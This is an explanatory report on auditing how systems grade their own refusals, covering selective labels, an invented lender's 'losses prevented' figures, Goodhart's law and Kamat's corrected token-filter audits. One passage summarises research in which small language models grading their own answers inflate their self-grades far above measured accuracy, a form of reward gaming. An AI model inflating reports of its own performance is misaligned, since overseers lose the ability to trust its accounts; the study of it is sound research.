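# How automated systems grade their own refusals, and how to audit the grades

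## What it means for a system to grade its own refusals

Many organisations use software to decide which cases to accept and which to refuse. A lender's model declines loan applications, a trading program passes over assets, a hiring filter rejects applicants, and an AI assistant refuses some requests. The owners often give a board, a regulator or the public a figure for how well the refusals turned out, such as the bad loans avoided or the losing trades skipped. A *self-grade* is a score that a system, its owner or its own model gives to the system's decisions. This report covers self-grades for refusals.

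Self-grades of refusals have a particular weakness. Whether a refusal was right depends on what would have happened if the system had not refused. In most fields nobody ever observes this *counterfactual outcome*, so somebody has to supply a value for it before the refusal can be graded. In a self-grade, the party being graded supplies that value.

### Four cells, two of them empty

An invented lender will serve as the example throughout. Over a year it receives 10,000 applications, accepts 6,000 and refuses 4,000. Of the accepted borrowers, 5% default, meaning that they fail to repay. Sorting the applications by decision and by outcome gives four cells:

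| | Repays | Defaults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Refused | unknown | unknown | 4,000 |

The lender knows only that the bottom row adds up to 4,000. Some of those *refused cases* (options that the system declined) would have ended in default, so the lender was right to turn them away. Others are *false refusals*, cases that it should have accepted. Any grade for the refusals depends on how many fall into each group. The share of refusals that were right is the number of would-be defaulters in the bottom row divided by 4,000. The share of all bad borrowers that the lender caught is that same unknown number divided by the sum of that number and 300. The lender can compute the 5% default rate in the top row, but that rate describes only its acceptances. It would be 5% even if all 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid in full.

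Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave this gap its name. *Selective labels* are data in which outcomes exist only for the cases that somebody accepted. Their example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only if the judge does so can anyone see whether the defendant fails to come back to court. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, because the judge picked them. (The same paper proposes a method called contraction, which exploits the differences between decision-makers and belongs with the other ways of estimating refused outcomes.)

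The problem was known in medicine as "verification bias" before it got its current name. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found other instances in child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and social media moderation, and one in wildlife conservation.

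A data file can record a missing outcome as if it were a real one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as *Y* = *ZY*\*, where *Y*\* is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a refused one. Every refused case is therefore recorded as 0, whatever its true outcome. If the lender codes default as 1, its 4,000 refused applicants get the same 0 as borrowers who repaid, and a careless analyst will count them all as good customers. If the lender codes repayment as 1 instead, the analyst will count them all as defaulters and every refusal as a success.

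A more careful analyst will look for accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones and use their outcomes to estimate how the refused ones would have done. This often fails, for two reasons. First, the decision-maker may have known more than the file records. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, and a loan officer may have met the applicant, so two people who look alike on paper can differ in the respect that got one accepted and the other refused. Second, the method can fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that even then, the standard corrections for a skewed sample often cannot deal with selective labels. For example, if a lender refuses every applicant below some credit score, there are no accepted borrowers below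 that score to compare anyone with.

A lender that is about to replace its loan officers with a model can use old repayment records to check some of the model's refusals, but only for applicants the officers approved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to test a model against its officers' past decisions. If the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. There was no such record for applicants the officers had refused but the model would have approved. Once the model makes the decisions, the applicants it refuses get no loans, so its refusals no longer produce repayment records.

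D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also points out that the two kinds of mistake harm different parties. A bad loan shows up as a loss in the lender's accounts, while a false refusal mainly harms the applicant, and the lender does not see it. The lender therefore gets steady evidence that it has been too lenient and hardly any that it has been too strict.

### Three kinds of refusal

An auditor should first find out what happens to the outcome after the system refuses, because the severity of the gap depends on it.

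Some outcomes occur whatever the system decides. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) studies a program that screens crypto tokens on a decentralised exchange, a market that runs on software without a central operator. When the program rejects a token, the token keeps trading, and a separate tracker can log its price from the same feed that the program used. Although this is about as easy as the problem gets, Kamat could match a later price to only 1,455 of 2,997 rejections, or 48.55%. A correction of October 2026 traces the gaps to the tracker: 731 of the rejections came before it took its first sample, and each new rejection of a token ended the follow-up of the previous one. Checking how many rejections have a recorded outcome matters for other systems too, but the percentage does not carry over to them because the data come from one trading venue over less than nine days.

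Kamat notes that even a complete price record would not show exactly what would have happened if the system had traded. A purchase might have moved the price, or might not have gone through at the displayed price. The auditor of a trading system therefore needs to check both how many refusals have a logged price and how far that price is from what a trade would have earned. The difference could be large for thinly traded tokens.

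A loan differs from a medical test because its outcome exists only if the lender accepts the applicant. A later test can show whether an untested patient has the disease, but no later test can show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, or whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise distinguishes a label that exists for everyone but stays hidden from one that is undefined for the people the system rejects. Kamat allows one exception, where the applicant turns up again through another channel, such as a second lender that might have granted a similar loan, though probably on different terms. Otherwise the auditor must either get the lender to accept some of the people it would have refused, or estimate the outcomes.

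With an AI assistant, often no later event shows whether a refusal was correct. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the assistant declines to answer. The user may or may not have wanted to clean a bathroom safely. If the assistant had answered, its owner would usually have learned nothing about what the user did next, so for such systems the accepted row of the table is mostly empty too. Following up refused requests, or granting a few of them as a test, does not produce a repayment record or a price. The grade then has to come from judging the request against some standard, and the audit has to examine who makes that judgement and whether the standard is sensible.

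### What the lender reports

The invented lender has no outcomes for the 4,000 applicants it refused, so it fills them in with estimates, a step called *imputation*. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* writes the completed label as *AY* + (1 − *A*)*Ŷ*, where *A* is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a refused one. The label is therefore the real outcome *Y* for accepted cases and the prediction *Ŷ* for refused ones. The lender takes *Ŷ* from its own model, which predicts that 20% of the refused applicants would default.

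A repaid loan earns the lender 100, and a default loses it 900. A group of borrowers breaks even at a default rate of 10%, because nine gains of 100 offset one loss of 900. At a default rate of 20%, the 4,000 refused applicants would have produced 800 defaults, with losses of 900 each, or 720,000 in total. The lender reports this sum as "losses prevented".

That number leaves out the other 3,200 applicants. By the lender's own estimate, they would have repaid, and turning them away cost 320,000 in forgone profit. Subtracting this from the gross figure leaves 400,000. Another problem is that the gross figure can never fall below zero, so even a lender that refused everyone could report prevented losses.

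The net figure is the right one to ask for, but it still rests on the 20%. If *p* is the default rate among the refused, the refusals are worth 4,000 × (900*p* − 100(1 − *p*)), or 4,000,000*p* − 400,000. Each percentage point of assumed default is worth 40,000. Here is the calculation for the lender's estimate, for break-even, and for a true rate of 8%:

| Default rate among the refused | "Losses prevented" | Forgone profit | Net value of the refusals |
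|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720,000 | 320,000 | +400,000 |
| 10% | 360,000 | 360,000 | 0 |
| 8% | 288,000 | 368,000 | −80,000 |

If the true rate is 8%, the refusals cost the lender 80,000, yet it could still announce 288,000 of losses prevented. The model would have correctly ranked the refused applicants as riskier than the accepted ones, at 8% against 5%, but its cutoff would have been too strict. Some of the refusals may still have been right, since some of the 4,000 applicants may well be above the break-even rate.

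The lender can observe the results of the 6,000 loans it accepted. Borrowers who repaid brought in 570,000, and those who did not lost the lender 270,000, for a profit of 300,000. The reported value of the refusals, gross or net, is larger than this profit, and it depends on a default rate that nobody measured.

### When the measured party writes the measure

This would matter little if errors in the 20% were as likely to be too low as too high, and if the lender treated both alike. Goodhart's law gives a general reason to doubt that the lender would. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026)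 recounts this history and applies the law to the benchmarks on which developers compare AI models. As developers tune their models to a benchmark and report selectively, the score comes to reflect the tuning more than the ability it was meant to measure.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes this with three symbols: *G* is the goal, *M* is the measure that somebody optimises in its place, and *ξ* is the gap between them, so *G* = *M* + *ξ*. In the lending example, *G* is the true value of the refusals and *M* is the lender's net figure. If the true default rate is 8%, *G* is −80,000, *M* is 400,000 and *ξ* is −480,000.

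The lender controls the measure it is judged by, unlike the measured party in the usual telling of Goodhart's law. A school can drill its pupils for an exam, but somebody else sets and marks it. The lender can raise *M* by refusing the right people, which is hard, or by assuming a higher default rate for the people it has already refused, which only requires editing one line in a spreadsheet. Raising the assumed rate from 15% to 20% doubles the net value from 200,000 to 400,000 without changing any decisions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that improve themselves in rounds and revise their own judge as they do so. Scores from different rounds are then no longer on the same scale, and the curve can rise solely because the criterion changed.

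None of this requires bad intent. A team may update its default model for good reasons and never check whether last year's grade used the old one. The people who designed the policy will recheck an estimate that makes the refusals look costly, but probably not one that makes them look profitable. In the simplest arrangement, the lender grades its refusals with the same model that made them, so the prediction of default that led it to refuse an applicant is also treated as proof that the refusal was right.

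Some experimental evidence suggests that inflated self-grades can arise without a reward for them. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in a sentence. In one version, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. On summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was near 0.05. In another version, the model still graded itself, but its reward came only from an outside score. Its self-grades on summaries were still about 0.55 above the measured accuracy. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-grades were close to the measured accuracy or below it.

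The 0.55 should be read with caution. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score badly. Some of the excess may come from the model and ROUGE using different scales. The models were also small, and none of the tasks involved refusing anything. Auditors should still worry about the pattern, because the inflation was worst where nothing clear-cut could contradict the grade, and most refused cases are like that.

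A self-grade can also be too low. If loan officers turned people down for good reasons that never reached the file, the refused applicants are riskier than their files suggest, and a model trained on accepted borrowers will underestimate how often those applicants would default. Refusals can also be worthwhile even when the grade is inflated. If the true default rate were 12%, the lender's figure of 400,000 would be five times too high, but its refusals would still have been worth 80,000. An auditor cannot tell from the self-grade alone which of these situations the lender is in.

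The checks start with the scoring rule, the set of definitions that turns outcomes into a grade. They then cover who supplied the missing outcomes and how far to trust a model that judges its own decisions. The next step is to find real outcomes by accepting a random share of the cases the system would refuse, or to estimate them where nobody can do that. Refusals by AI assistants need separate treatment. The last check is whether the auditor is independent of the system.

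## Testing whether the scoring rule is generous

An auditor can't check a grade such as "720,000 in losses prevented" without knowing what the lender counts as a loss, over what period and for whom. Those definitions make up the scoring rule. The auditor needs them in writing before looking at any data, because the rule may be a *generous metric*, one under which even refusals made without skill get good grades.

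### Writing the grade out as a claim

The lender's grade becomes checkable once it reads something like this: of the 4,000 applicants the lender refused last year, 800 would have fallen 90 days behind on their payments within 24 months of taking out a loan, while 300 of the 6,000 accepted borrowers did so over the same period. That sentence fixes an event, a threshold, a time window, a unit and a comparison group. It still lacks a tie-break for borrowers who fall 90 days behind and later repay in full. Each of the six parts leaves room for a choice that flatters the refusals:

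| Part | In the lender's claim | A choice that flatters the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Missed payments on this loan | Missed payments on any debt |
| Threshold | 90 days late | 30 days late |
| Window | 24 months for both groups | 12 months for accepted borrowers, the full term for refused ones |
| Unit | One applicant | One application, so that a person who applies three times counts three times |
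| Tie-break | Late, then repaid in full, counts as repaid | The same borrower counts as a default |
| Comparison group | The accepted borrowers | None |

These choices can be honest. A lender may have a good reason to treat a payment 30 days late as a default, for example. But it then has to apply the same definition to the borrowers it accepted, and it can no longer assume a loss of 900 per default, because many people who are a month late eventually pay.

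### Refusing everyone, and refusing at random

An auditor can test the rule without new outcome data by calculating the grade it would give a policy that refuses everyone. If that policy scores better than the one under audit, the rule rewards refusal itself.

"Losses prevented" fails this test. If the lender had refused all 10,000 applicants, it could have claimed credit for 1,100 defaults, the 300 real ones plus the 800 it had estimated, and reported 990,000 in losses prevented. It would also have given up the 300,000 profit it actually made on its accepted loans.

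The share of bad borrowers that the lender caught fails too, because it rises from 73% to 100% when the lender refuses everyone. The share of refusals that were right does better, falling from 20% to 11%. But a lender could push that share close to 100% by refusing only the few applicants who are almost certain to default and lending to everyone else, including many who will not repay. Any rule is therefore worth testing at both extremes.

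A second test computes the *no-skill baseline*, the grade that refusals made at random, or without information, would receive under the same rule. The lender estimates that 11% of all applicants are bad borrowers, so if it had chosen its 4,000 refusals at random, it would have caught about 440 bad borrowers.

| Policy | "Losses prevented" | Forgone profit | Net value of the refusals | Profit on accepted loans |
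|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's 4,000 refusals | 720,000 | 320,000 | +400,000 | 300,000 |
| 4,000 refusals by lot | 396,000 | 356,000 | +40,000 | −60,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 990,000 | 890,000 | +100,000 | 0 |
| Accept everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100,000 |

The lottery's headline figure would be 396,000, more than half of what the lender reports. The gross figure ranks the lender with no customers first. The net value is a better measure because it ranks the four policies in the same order as profit does. It always exceeds the profit by 100,000, which is what the lender would lose by accepting everyone.

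These numbers all assume that 20% of the refused would have defaulted. If the true rate were 8%, the lender's refusals would have cost it 80,000, and 4,000 random refusals would have cost 152,000. A system can therefore beat the no-skill baseline by a wide margin and still refuse too many cases.

### Kamat's audit of a token-trading system

Arati Kamat, who wrote the follow-up study of rejected tokens, has published several papers on the rejections made by Kamat's own trading system. The system trades crypto tokens on Solana, a blockchain with a large market in "memecoins", tokens that mostly have no business behind them. This is one independent researcher's work on one system, and Kamat has pending patent applications related to it. Corrections of October 2026 withdrew a good part of the results. They also withdrew every numerical result in *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (Kamat,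 2026), a separate study of groups of wallets that buy new tokens together, because its records of buyers included sales and missed many purchases. The papers are not a sound basis for estimating how well trading filters work in general. They are useful here because Kamat published the scoring rule, the data and the mistakes, so a reader can follow how each definition changed the grade.

Kamat (2026), in *Outcome-Classified Precision Auditing of Filter Rules in Algorithmic DEX Trading*, graded 2,402 rejections that eight filters made over 13 days in April 2026. A tracker logged each rejected token's price for up to 24 hours. A script then compared every later price with the first one logged after the rejection, and sorted the rejections into five tiers.

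| Tier | Condition within 24 hours of the rejection | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | At least two prices, the lowest at or below 50% of the first | 418 |
| Missed | At least two prices, the highest at or above 200% of the first | 112 |
| Saved (early death) | Only one price, at most 60 minutes after the rejection | 1,236 |
| Flat | At least two prices, neither threshold reached | 636 |
| Unclassifiable | No valid first price, or a single price after more than 60 minutes | 0 |

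A token that both halved and doubled counted as a miss. With both kinds of save included, the ratio of saves to misses is 1,654 to 112, or 14.8 to 1. Without the early deaths, it is 418 to 112, or 3.7 to 1. Counting early deaths as saves therefore made the filters look about four times as good, even though the tracker had the least data on those tokens.

The early-death tier was based on the assumption that a token with only one logged price had probably vanished from the price feed. Its creators might have run off with the buyers' money (a "rug pull"), in which case rejecting it was correct. Kamat did not fully trust this assumption even in the original version. A second data file recorded whether tokens later reached a state called "gone", and tokens in the early-death tier did so slightly less often than the other rejected tokens (48.9% against 57.6%). Kamat therefore made 3.7 to 1 the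 headline result and kept 14.8 to 1 as a side result.

The real cause was that each new rejection of a token restarted the tracker's record, as in the follow-up study. In 1,235 of the 1,236 cases, the system had rejected the same token again about 10 minutes later, and the tracker went on logging its price under the new rejection. Because the tokens had not died, Kamat withdrew the tier and the 14.8 to 1 ratio. Kamat also withdrew the comparison with the second file, because "gone" described the state of the tracker, not the token. *RED-2400* (Kamat, 2026), which describes that dataset, reports that 167 of the 377 tokens that reached "gone" later came back.

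Two simple checks would have exposed the problem earlier. The first was to count the distinct tokens among the 1,236 early deaths. There were only 399, and a token can die only once. The second was to search the price file for later entries on the supposedly dead tokens. In one chart in the original paper, every single-price rejection had its price within the first hour. The caption presented this sharp pattern as support for the early-death reading, but a tracker that restarts after 10 minutes produces the same pattern.

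Kamat also withdrew the claim that every filter with enough data had more saves than misses. One of them had three of each. The labels linking rejections to filters were also unreliable. In 481 cases, a different filter had rejected the token during the previous 24 hours, and in 365 of those the log had the earlier filter's label. A single filter's grade could therefore include another filter's outcomes.

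### How often a price halves before it doubles

Excluding the early deaths, the filters avoided 3.7 large falls for every large rise they missed. To judge whether that is a good grade, an auditor has to know what ratio a filter without skill would get.

The simplest case is a price that is a fair game, meaning that it has no tendency to rise or fall on average, so that its expected future value always equals its present value. Let the price start at 1 and move continuously, and stop watching as soon as it reaches either 0.5 or 2. Call the chance that it reaches 0.5 first *p*. The expected price at the moment of stopping must equal the starting price, so

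0.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 1,

which gives *p* = 2/3. Two out of three such tokens halve before they double. A filter that rejected tokens by coin toss would score 2 to 1.

The ratio is uneven because a fall to half loses 50%, while a doubling gains 100%. A price with no overall tendency to rise or fall therefore has to halve twice as often as it doubles, and two avoided losses of 50 offset one missed gain of 100. Kamat's audit originally counted a filter as good if it had more saves than misses. That test would have passed a filter with three saves for every two misses, even though it would avoid losses of 150 and miss gains of 200.

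The same calculation works for other thresholds. If a save means the token falls to *a* times its starting price and a miss means it rises to *b* times, the no-skill ratio of saves to misses is (*b* − 1)/(1 − *a*). Thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 times the starting price give 1 to 1. If the owner keeps the save threshold at 0.5 but counts a miss only when the token rises to five times its starting price, random rejections score 8 to 1. The owner can therefore improve the system's grade by raising the threshold for a miss, without changing any of its decisions.

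The no-skill ratio also depends on how the rule scores a token whose price both halves and doubles. The calculation above scores it by whichever threshold the price reaches first, but Kamat's rule always counts it as missed. If a fair-game price has already fallen to 0.5, its chance *q* of climbing to 2 before it dwindles to nothing satisfies 2*q* = 0.5, so *q* is 1/4. Over a very long window, then, a quarter of the two thirds that halved first will go on to double, and the rule moves these tokens, a sixth of the total, from saved to missed. Each group then contains half the tokens, and the no-skill ratio drops to 1 to 1. Over shorter windows, the ratio for a price with steady percentage swings lies between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, depending on how many tokens have time to do both.

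Under the opposite tie-break, which counts a token that both doubles and halves as saved, the ratio has no upper limit. Given enough time, nearly every fair-game token falls by half, including those that doubled first, so almost no misses remain. Kamat chose the stricter version and pointed out that the other would have given a higher ratio. Kamat also reports that the tie-break affects only a small minority of the 2,402 rejections, but that minority could still be a large part of the 112 misses. If 50 of those misses had also halved, the opposite tie-break would turn 418 to 112 into 468 to 62, or 7.5 to 1.

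Real token prices also jump, and the tracker logged them only every 10 minutes, so a token may already be at three times its first price when it is first recorded above double. Such overshooting raises the no-skill ratio. If tokens averaged 2.87 times their first price when first recorded above double, and falling tokens stopped at exactly half, first-threshold scoring would give a fair game a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Sudden collapses lower the ratio. If falling tokens dropped straight to zero, the equation would be 0 × *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 1, and the ratio would be 1 to 1. The 2 to 1 figure therefore applies to an idealised price, and the true baseline for this market could be higher or lower.

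### The missing comparison group

The observed ratio of 3.7 to 1 is higher than the idealised baseline under either way of handling ties. Among the rejections with a large logged price move, falls were much more common than rises. Skilled filters would produce that result, but so would a market in which most new tokens lose value, because even randomly picked tokens would then halve far more often than they double.

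To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same count on tokens the filters did not reject, using the same tracker, first-price method and 24-hour window. If those tokens also had a ratio of 3.7 to 1, the filters would have shown no ability to tell tokens apart. If the ratio were 1.5 to 1, the filters would have picked out worse tokens, though whether that made money would still depend on the size of the moves. Kamat's audit does not include this count. The correction now describes 3.7 to 1 as a descriptive count that is not by itself evidence of skill. It adds that a rebuilt analysis, which reconstructs each price path from all samples of the token, supersedes the ratio. Kamat neither reports a result from that analysis nor cites it, so it is still unknown whether these filters have any skill.

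Each filter needs its own comparison group, because each rejects tokens for a different reason. *Do Two On-Chain Observation Pipelines See the Same Tokens?* (Kamat, 2026) lists the reasons in a later batch of rejections, from June and July 2026. Some filters reject tokens whose price has been falling, others reject by market value or time of day, and one rejects tokens with a surplus of sellers. A time-of-day filter rejects tokens that appear in certain hours, so the natural comparison is with similar tokens from other hours. Tokens rejected for falling prices should be compared with tokens of similar age and market value whose prices had not been falling. A single ratio for all the filters would hide these differences.

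An auditor also can't simply borrow tokens from another dataset for comparison. The same paper compares the rejected tokens with those logged by a second program of Kamat's, which watched the same trading platform for groups of coordinated buyers. Over 17.5 days the two programs recorded 2,360 different tokens, with only five in common. Any difference between the two sets could come entirely from what each program was set up to collect.

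A lender faces a similar problem when it compares refused applicants with accepted ones. It expects the refused group to default more often, which is why it refused them. A higher default rate, if real, shows that the lender's model has some skill. To judge a rule it added last year, the lender has to compare the applicants refused by that rule with those who pass both the old rules and the new one.

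### How long the tracker watched

Follow-up time can change a grade more than any of the thresholds. Kamat (2026), in *Hour-Aware Adaptive Risk Management for Autonomous Memecoin Trading on Solana DEXs*, ran the trading system for 15 days on paper, with simulated purchases at live prices, and followed 184 rejections from a two-day stretch of that period. In 33 of them, or 17.9%, the token lost at least half its value. The rate depends heavily on how long the tracker kept watching:

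| Time watched | Rejections | Token halved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 111 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 to 6 hours | 25 | 6 | 24.0% |
| 6 to 12 hours | 14 | 8 | 57.1% |
| Over 12 hours | 34 | 19 | 55.9% |
| All | 184 | 33 | 17.9% |

Among the 48 rejections with at least six hours of follow-up, 27 tokens (56.25%) halved in price. The 17.9% figure is lower because of censoring, meaning that tracking stopped before some tokens had time to halve. The median follow-up was 10 minutes. In 87 of the 184 cases, the tracker logged only one price, so no fall could be recorded. Kamat now treats 56.25% as the main result and 17.9% as a lower bound.

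The higher figure also has problems. The 48 cases are not a random sample of the 184. If the tracker that restarted its records in the larger audit also recorded these rejections, as the overlapping dates suggest, the tokens with long follow-up are mostly those that the system did not soon reject again, and they may behave differently. A longer window is also not always better. In the simulated trades, the median holding time was 3.6 minutes for winners and 0.6 minutes for losers, so if a token halved six hours after its rejection, the system would usually have sold it long before. For this system, a one-day window mostly measures falls that happen after the sale, and a tracker that records a price every 10 minutes is too slow to measure falls that happen before it.

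The share of tokens that halved also has no fixed baseline for a filter without skill. Like "losses prevented", it counts only falls, and it rises with longer windows and larger price swings whether or not the filter has any skill. Kamat treats 26% of all logged prices being at or below half of the first price as a sign that the filters carry some information, but supporting that conclusion would require the same figure for tokens that the filters let through.

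Uneven follow-up can also distort comparisons between filters. In the same data, the filter that looked best had a halving rate of 80%, but it had only five rejections and a median follow-up of more than 18 hours. The filter with the most rejections had a halving rate of 11.5% and a median follow-up of zero. Ranking the six filters by halving rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by follow-up time. Kamat therefore draws no conclusion about which filters are better.

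Censoring probably affects the 3.7 to 1 ratio too. In the larger audit, which logged prices every 10 minutes, the median rejection in the saved and missed tiers had 144 prices, or a full day of data. The median in the flat tier had five, or less than an hour. The tracker therefore stopped early on at least half of the 636 "flat" rejections, and the rule recorded them as tokens whose price hardly moved. An auditor should ask how many cases were followed for the whole window, and what the grade is on those cases alone.

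A log can also have gaps that its documentation does not mention. The stream of rejections that Kamat compared with the second program has no entries between 3 and 24 June 2026, although the published dataset's documentation describes the collection as continuous. Counting the rejections per day is enough to find such a gap.

The 15-day study also included a system that refused every trade. Kamat ran this stricter version, which had thirteen layers of checks, alongside the one that made 190 simulated trades. The stricter version would have scored at least as well on a count of falls avoided for the same tokens, because it turned down everything the looser version did and more. The paper says that additional safety layers improve the expected quality of each trade, but a version that made no trades provides no evidence for this.

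A count of saves and misses can mislead even with good data, as the looser version's record shows. Its 190 trades had a summed return of +117.7%, but without the best three, the sum would have been −50.6%. When a few trades make all the profit, a filter could have an excellent ratio of saves to misses and still lose money by rejecting three tokens like those. The ratio counts a token that doubled and one that rose fiftyfold as one miss each, so the auditor should also ask for the size of each save and miss.

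### One token, many refusals

Kamat's follow-up study had logged outcomes for 48.55% of rejections, but that share depends heavily on the unit of counting. The rejections involved only 457 tokens, one of which the system rejected 89 times. The average share per token was higher, at 77.71%, because the tokens with the most rejections had the poorest coverage. The tracker had logged a price for every token at least once, so an owner could truthfully have reported 100% coverage. That figure is almost useless for grading individual rejections, for which 48.55% is the relevant one.

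Counting each rejection separately can also inflate the amount saved. If the system rejects a token five times and the token then collapses, the rule may record up to five saves, although the system might have bought the token only once. The lender can overcount repeat applicants in the same way. If its 4,000 refusals came from 3,000 people who each wanted one loan, then at a 20% default rate it avoided 600 defaults, not 800, and its "losses prevented" should be 540,000.

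Repeated rejections of the same token also make a result look more certain than it is. The 184 rejections in the 15-day study came from 71 tokens, with as many as 12 from a single token. Several rejections of one token on the same afternoon share most of their price history, so they provide little more information than one rejection.

Repeated rejections of the same token could greatly weaken the evidence from the 3.7 to 1 ratio. At a baseline of 2 to 1, we would expect about 353 of the 530 saves and misses to be saves, and the audit found 418. If the 530 cases were independent, the difference would be about six standard deviations, far too large to be chance. If they instead came in groups of 6.56, the average number of rejections per token in the follow-up study, and all the cases in a group had the same outcome, the difference would be a little more than two standard deviations. The real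 figure is probably between these, and the auditor can estimate it better by counting each token once or by resampling whole tokens.

Decisions can also affect one another through the money they use. *AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI models as stock traders, gives an example in which GPT-6 Sol made 96 trades. A check flagged 41 as faulty or impossible to verify, and a replay of the trading period left those out. Another 22 orders failed in the replay because the account held different amounts of cash and stock, so only 33 trades remained. The return rose from 4.85% to 38.28%, but that increase does not measure what the 41 trades had cost, because the portfolio was different from the first omission onwards. A replay that left out only the 36 trades with confirmed faults still raised the return by 23.91 percentage points, and a single stock contributed 28.50 points, more than the net gain.

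Adding up the outcomes of all refusals assumes that the system could have accepted every one. A trading program with cash for ten purchases could not have made all 418 of the bad purchases it refused. A lender with funds for 7,000 loans could have accepted at most 1,000 of the people it refused, and its grade should reflect which 1,000 it would have chosen.

### Rules chosen after the results

An owner who can see the outcomes can pick definitions that favor them, sometimes without noticing. Kamat's trading system refused to trade at certain hours of the day, and the 15-day study looked at three hours that had stood out as the worst. The 17 trades entered in those hours lost 11.60% on average, while the other 173 gained 1.82%. This gap is weak evidence for refusing to trade then, because the three hours had stood out in the same 190 trades, and some hours will always come last. Although picking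 the worst hours exaggerates the gap, a statistical test still gave a p-value of 0.56, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

The result also depended on how trades were assigned to hours. An earlier analysis sorted them by the hour in which they ended, and the same three hours then showed an average loss of 17.85%, with a p-value of 0.218. Only 14 of the 190 trades fell into a different hour under the two methods, but they were unusually profitable, with an average gain of 11.36%. Winning trades lasted longer, so they were more likely to run past the end of the hour. Kamat reports both versions and presents neither as confirmed.

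The definition of a refusal is also a choice. An earlier version of the follow-up study, from May 2026, included cases where the system sold a token to limit a loss, which amounts to refusing to keep holding it. Kamat found that a notable proportion of those tokens later recovered, and concluded that the selling rule was too sensitive. An audit limited to refusals to buy would have missed this problem.

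The best protection against a generous scoring rule is a dated record showing that the rule was fixed before the outcomes came in. If the owner has none, the auditor can compute the grade under several reasonable versions of the rule and report each result alongside the no-skill baseline for that version. For the token filters, these versions would include both tie-breaks, two or three windows, and counts by token as well as by rejection. The owner should then have to explain any choice that raises the grade substantially.

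## Checking who supplies the missing outcomes

Even a scoring rule fixed in advance needs outcomes. The lender has none for its 4,000 refused applicants, so its grade depends on the 20% default rate that its own model supplied. An auditor has to find out where each outcome in the file came from, because a filled-in value can look exactly like a recorded one.

### How an estimate turns into data

Suppose the lender adds the 4,000 refused applicants to its loan file, entering 800 as defaults and 3,200 as repaid to match the model's 20%, and refits the model on all 10,000 rows. The refitted model again gives a default rate of 20% for the refused group, and the lender can now attach a margin of error to it. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.2 percentage points for 20% and 4,000 cases. The lender could report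 that between 18.8% and 21.2% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, although nobody has observed any of their outcomes and the true rate in this example is 8%.

The formula treats the 4,000 filled-in rows as 4,000 observations. More refusals make the problem worse. With 16,000 refused applicants, the margin of error would shrink to 0.6 points, but the estimate would be just as wrong.

Refitting can't correct the 20% either. Many lenders predict default with logistic regression, which chooses its coefficients so that the prediction errors, weighted by the applicants' characteristics, cancel out:

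Σ *x*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) = 0

Here *x*ᵢ is an applicant's characteristics, *y*ᵢ is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of default. The model fitted to the 6,000 accepted borrowers already satisfies this equation. If the lender adds each refused applicant with *y*ᵢ equal to *p*ᵢ, every added term is zero and the old coefficients still solve the equation. If the lender instead assigns each refused applicant a 0 or 1 at random, in the predicted proportions, the coefficients change slightly, in no particular direction.

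An auditor can demonstrate this by asking the lender to enter a different rate, such as 8%. The refitted model will then return 8%, with a margin of 0.8 points. The auditor should also ask for a column that marks each outcome as observed or filled in, and recompute the margins using only the observed rows. The refused group would have no rows left, so the lender would have no margin to report for it.

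Guessed outcomes can outnumber real ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records from LendingClub, an American online lender. In its sample of 390,644 applications from 2012, LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, so filling in the missing outcomes would add more than six guesses for every real one. The loan amount also has a different meaning in each group. For an issued loan, it can reflect a reduction by the credit department, while for a rejected application it is what the applicant asked for. A model fitted to the amounts of issued loans may misjudge those of rejected applications, so an auditor should check that each field means the same thing in both groups.

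### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders call this practice *reject inference*, and they have a good reason to attempt it, since they need a model that works for everyone who applies. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe a common version called extrapolation:

1. The lender fits a model to its accepted borrowers and uses it to score the refused applicants.
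2. It turns the scores into outcomes by choosing a cutoff and entering everyone above it as a defaulter.
3. It adds these applicants to the file and fits a new model to everyone.

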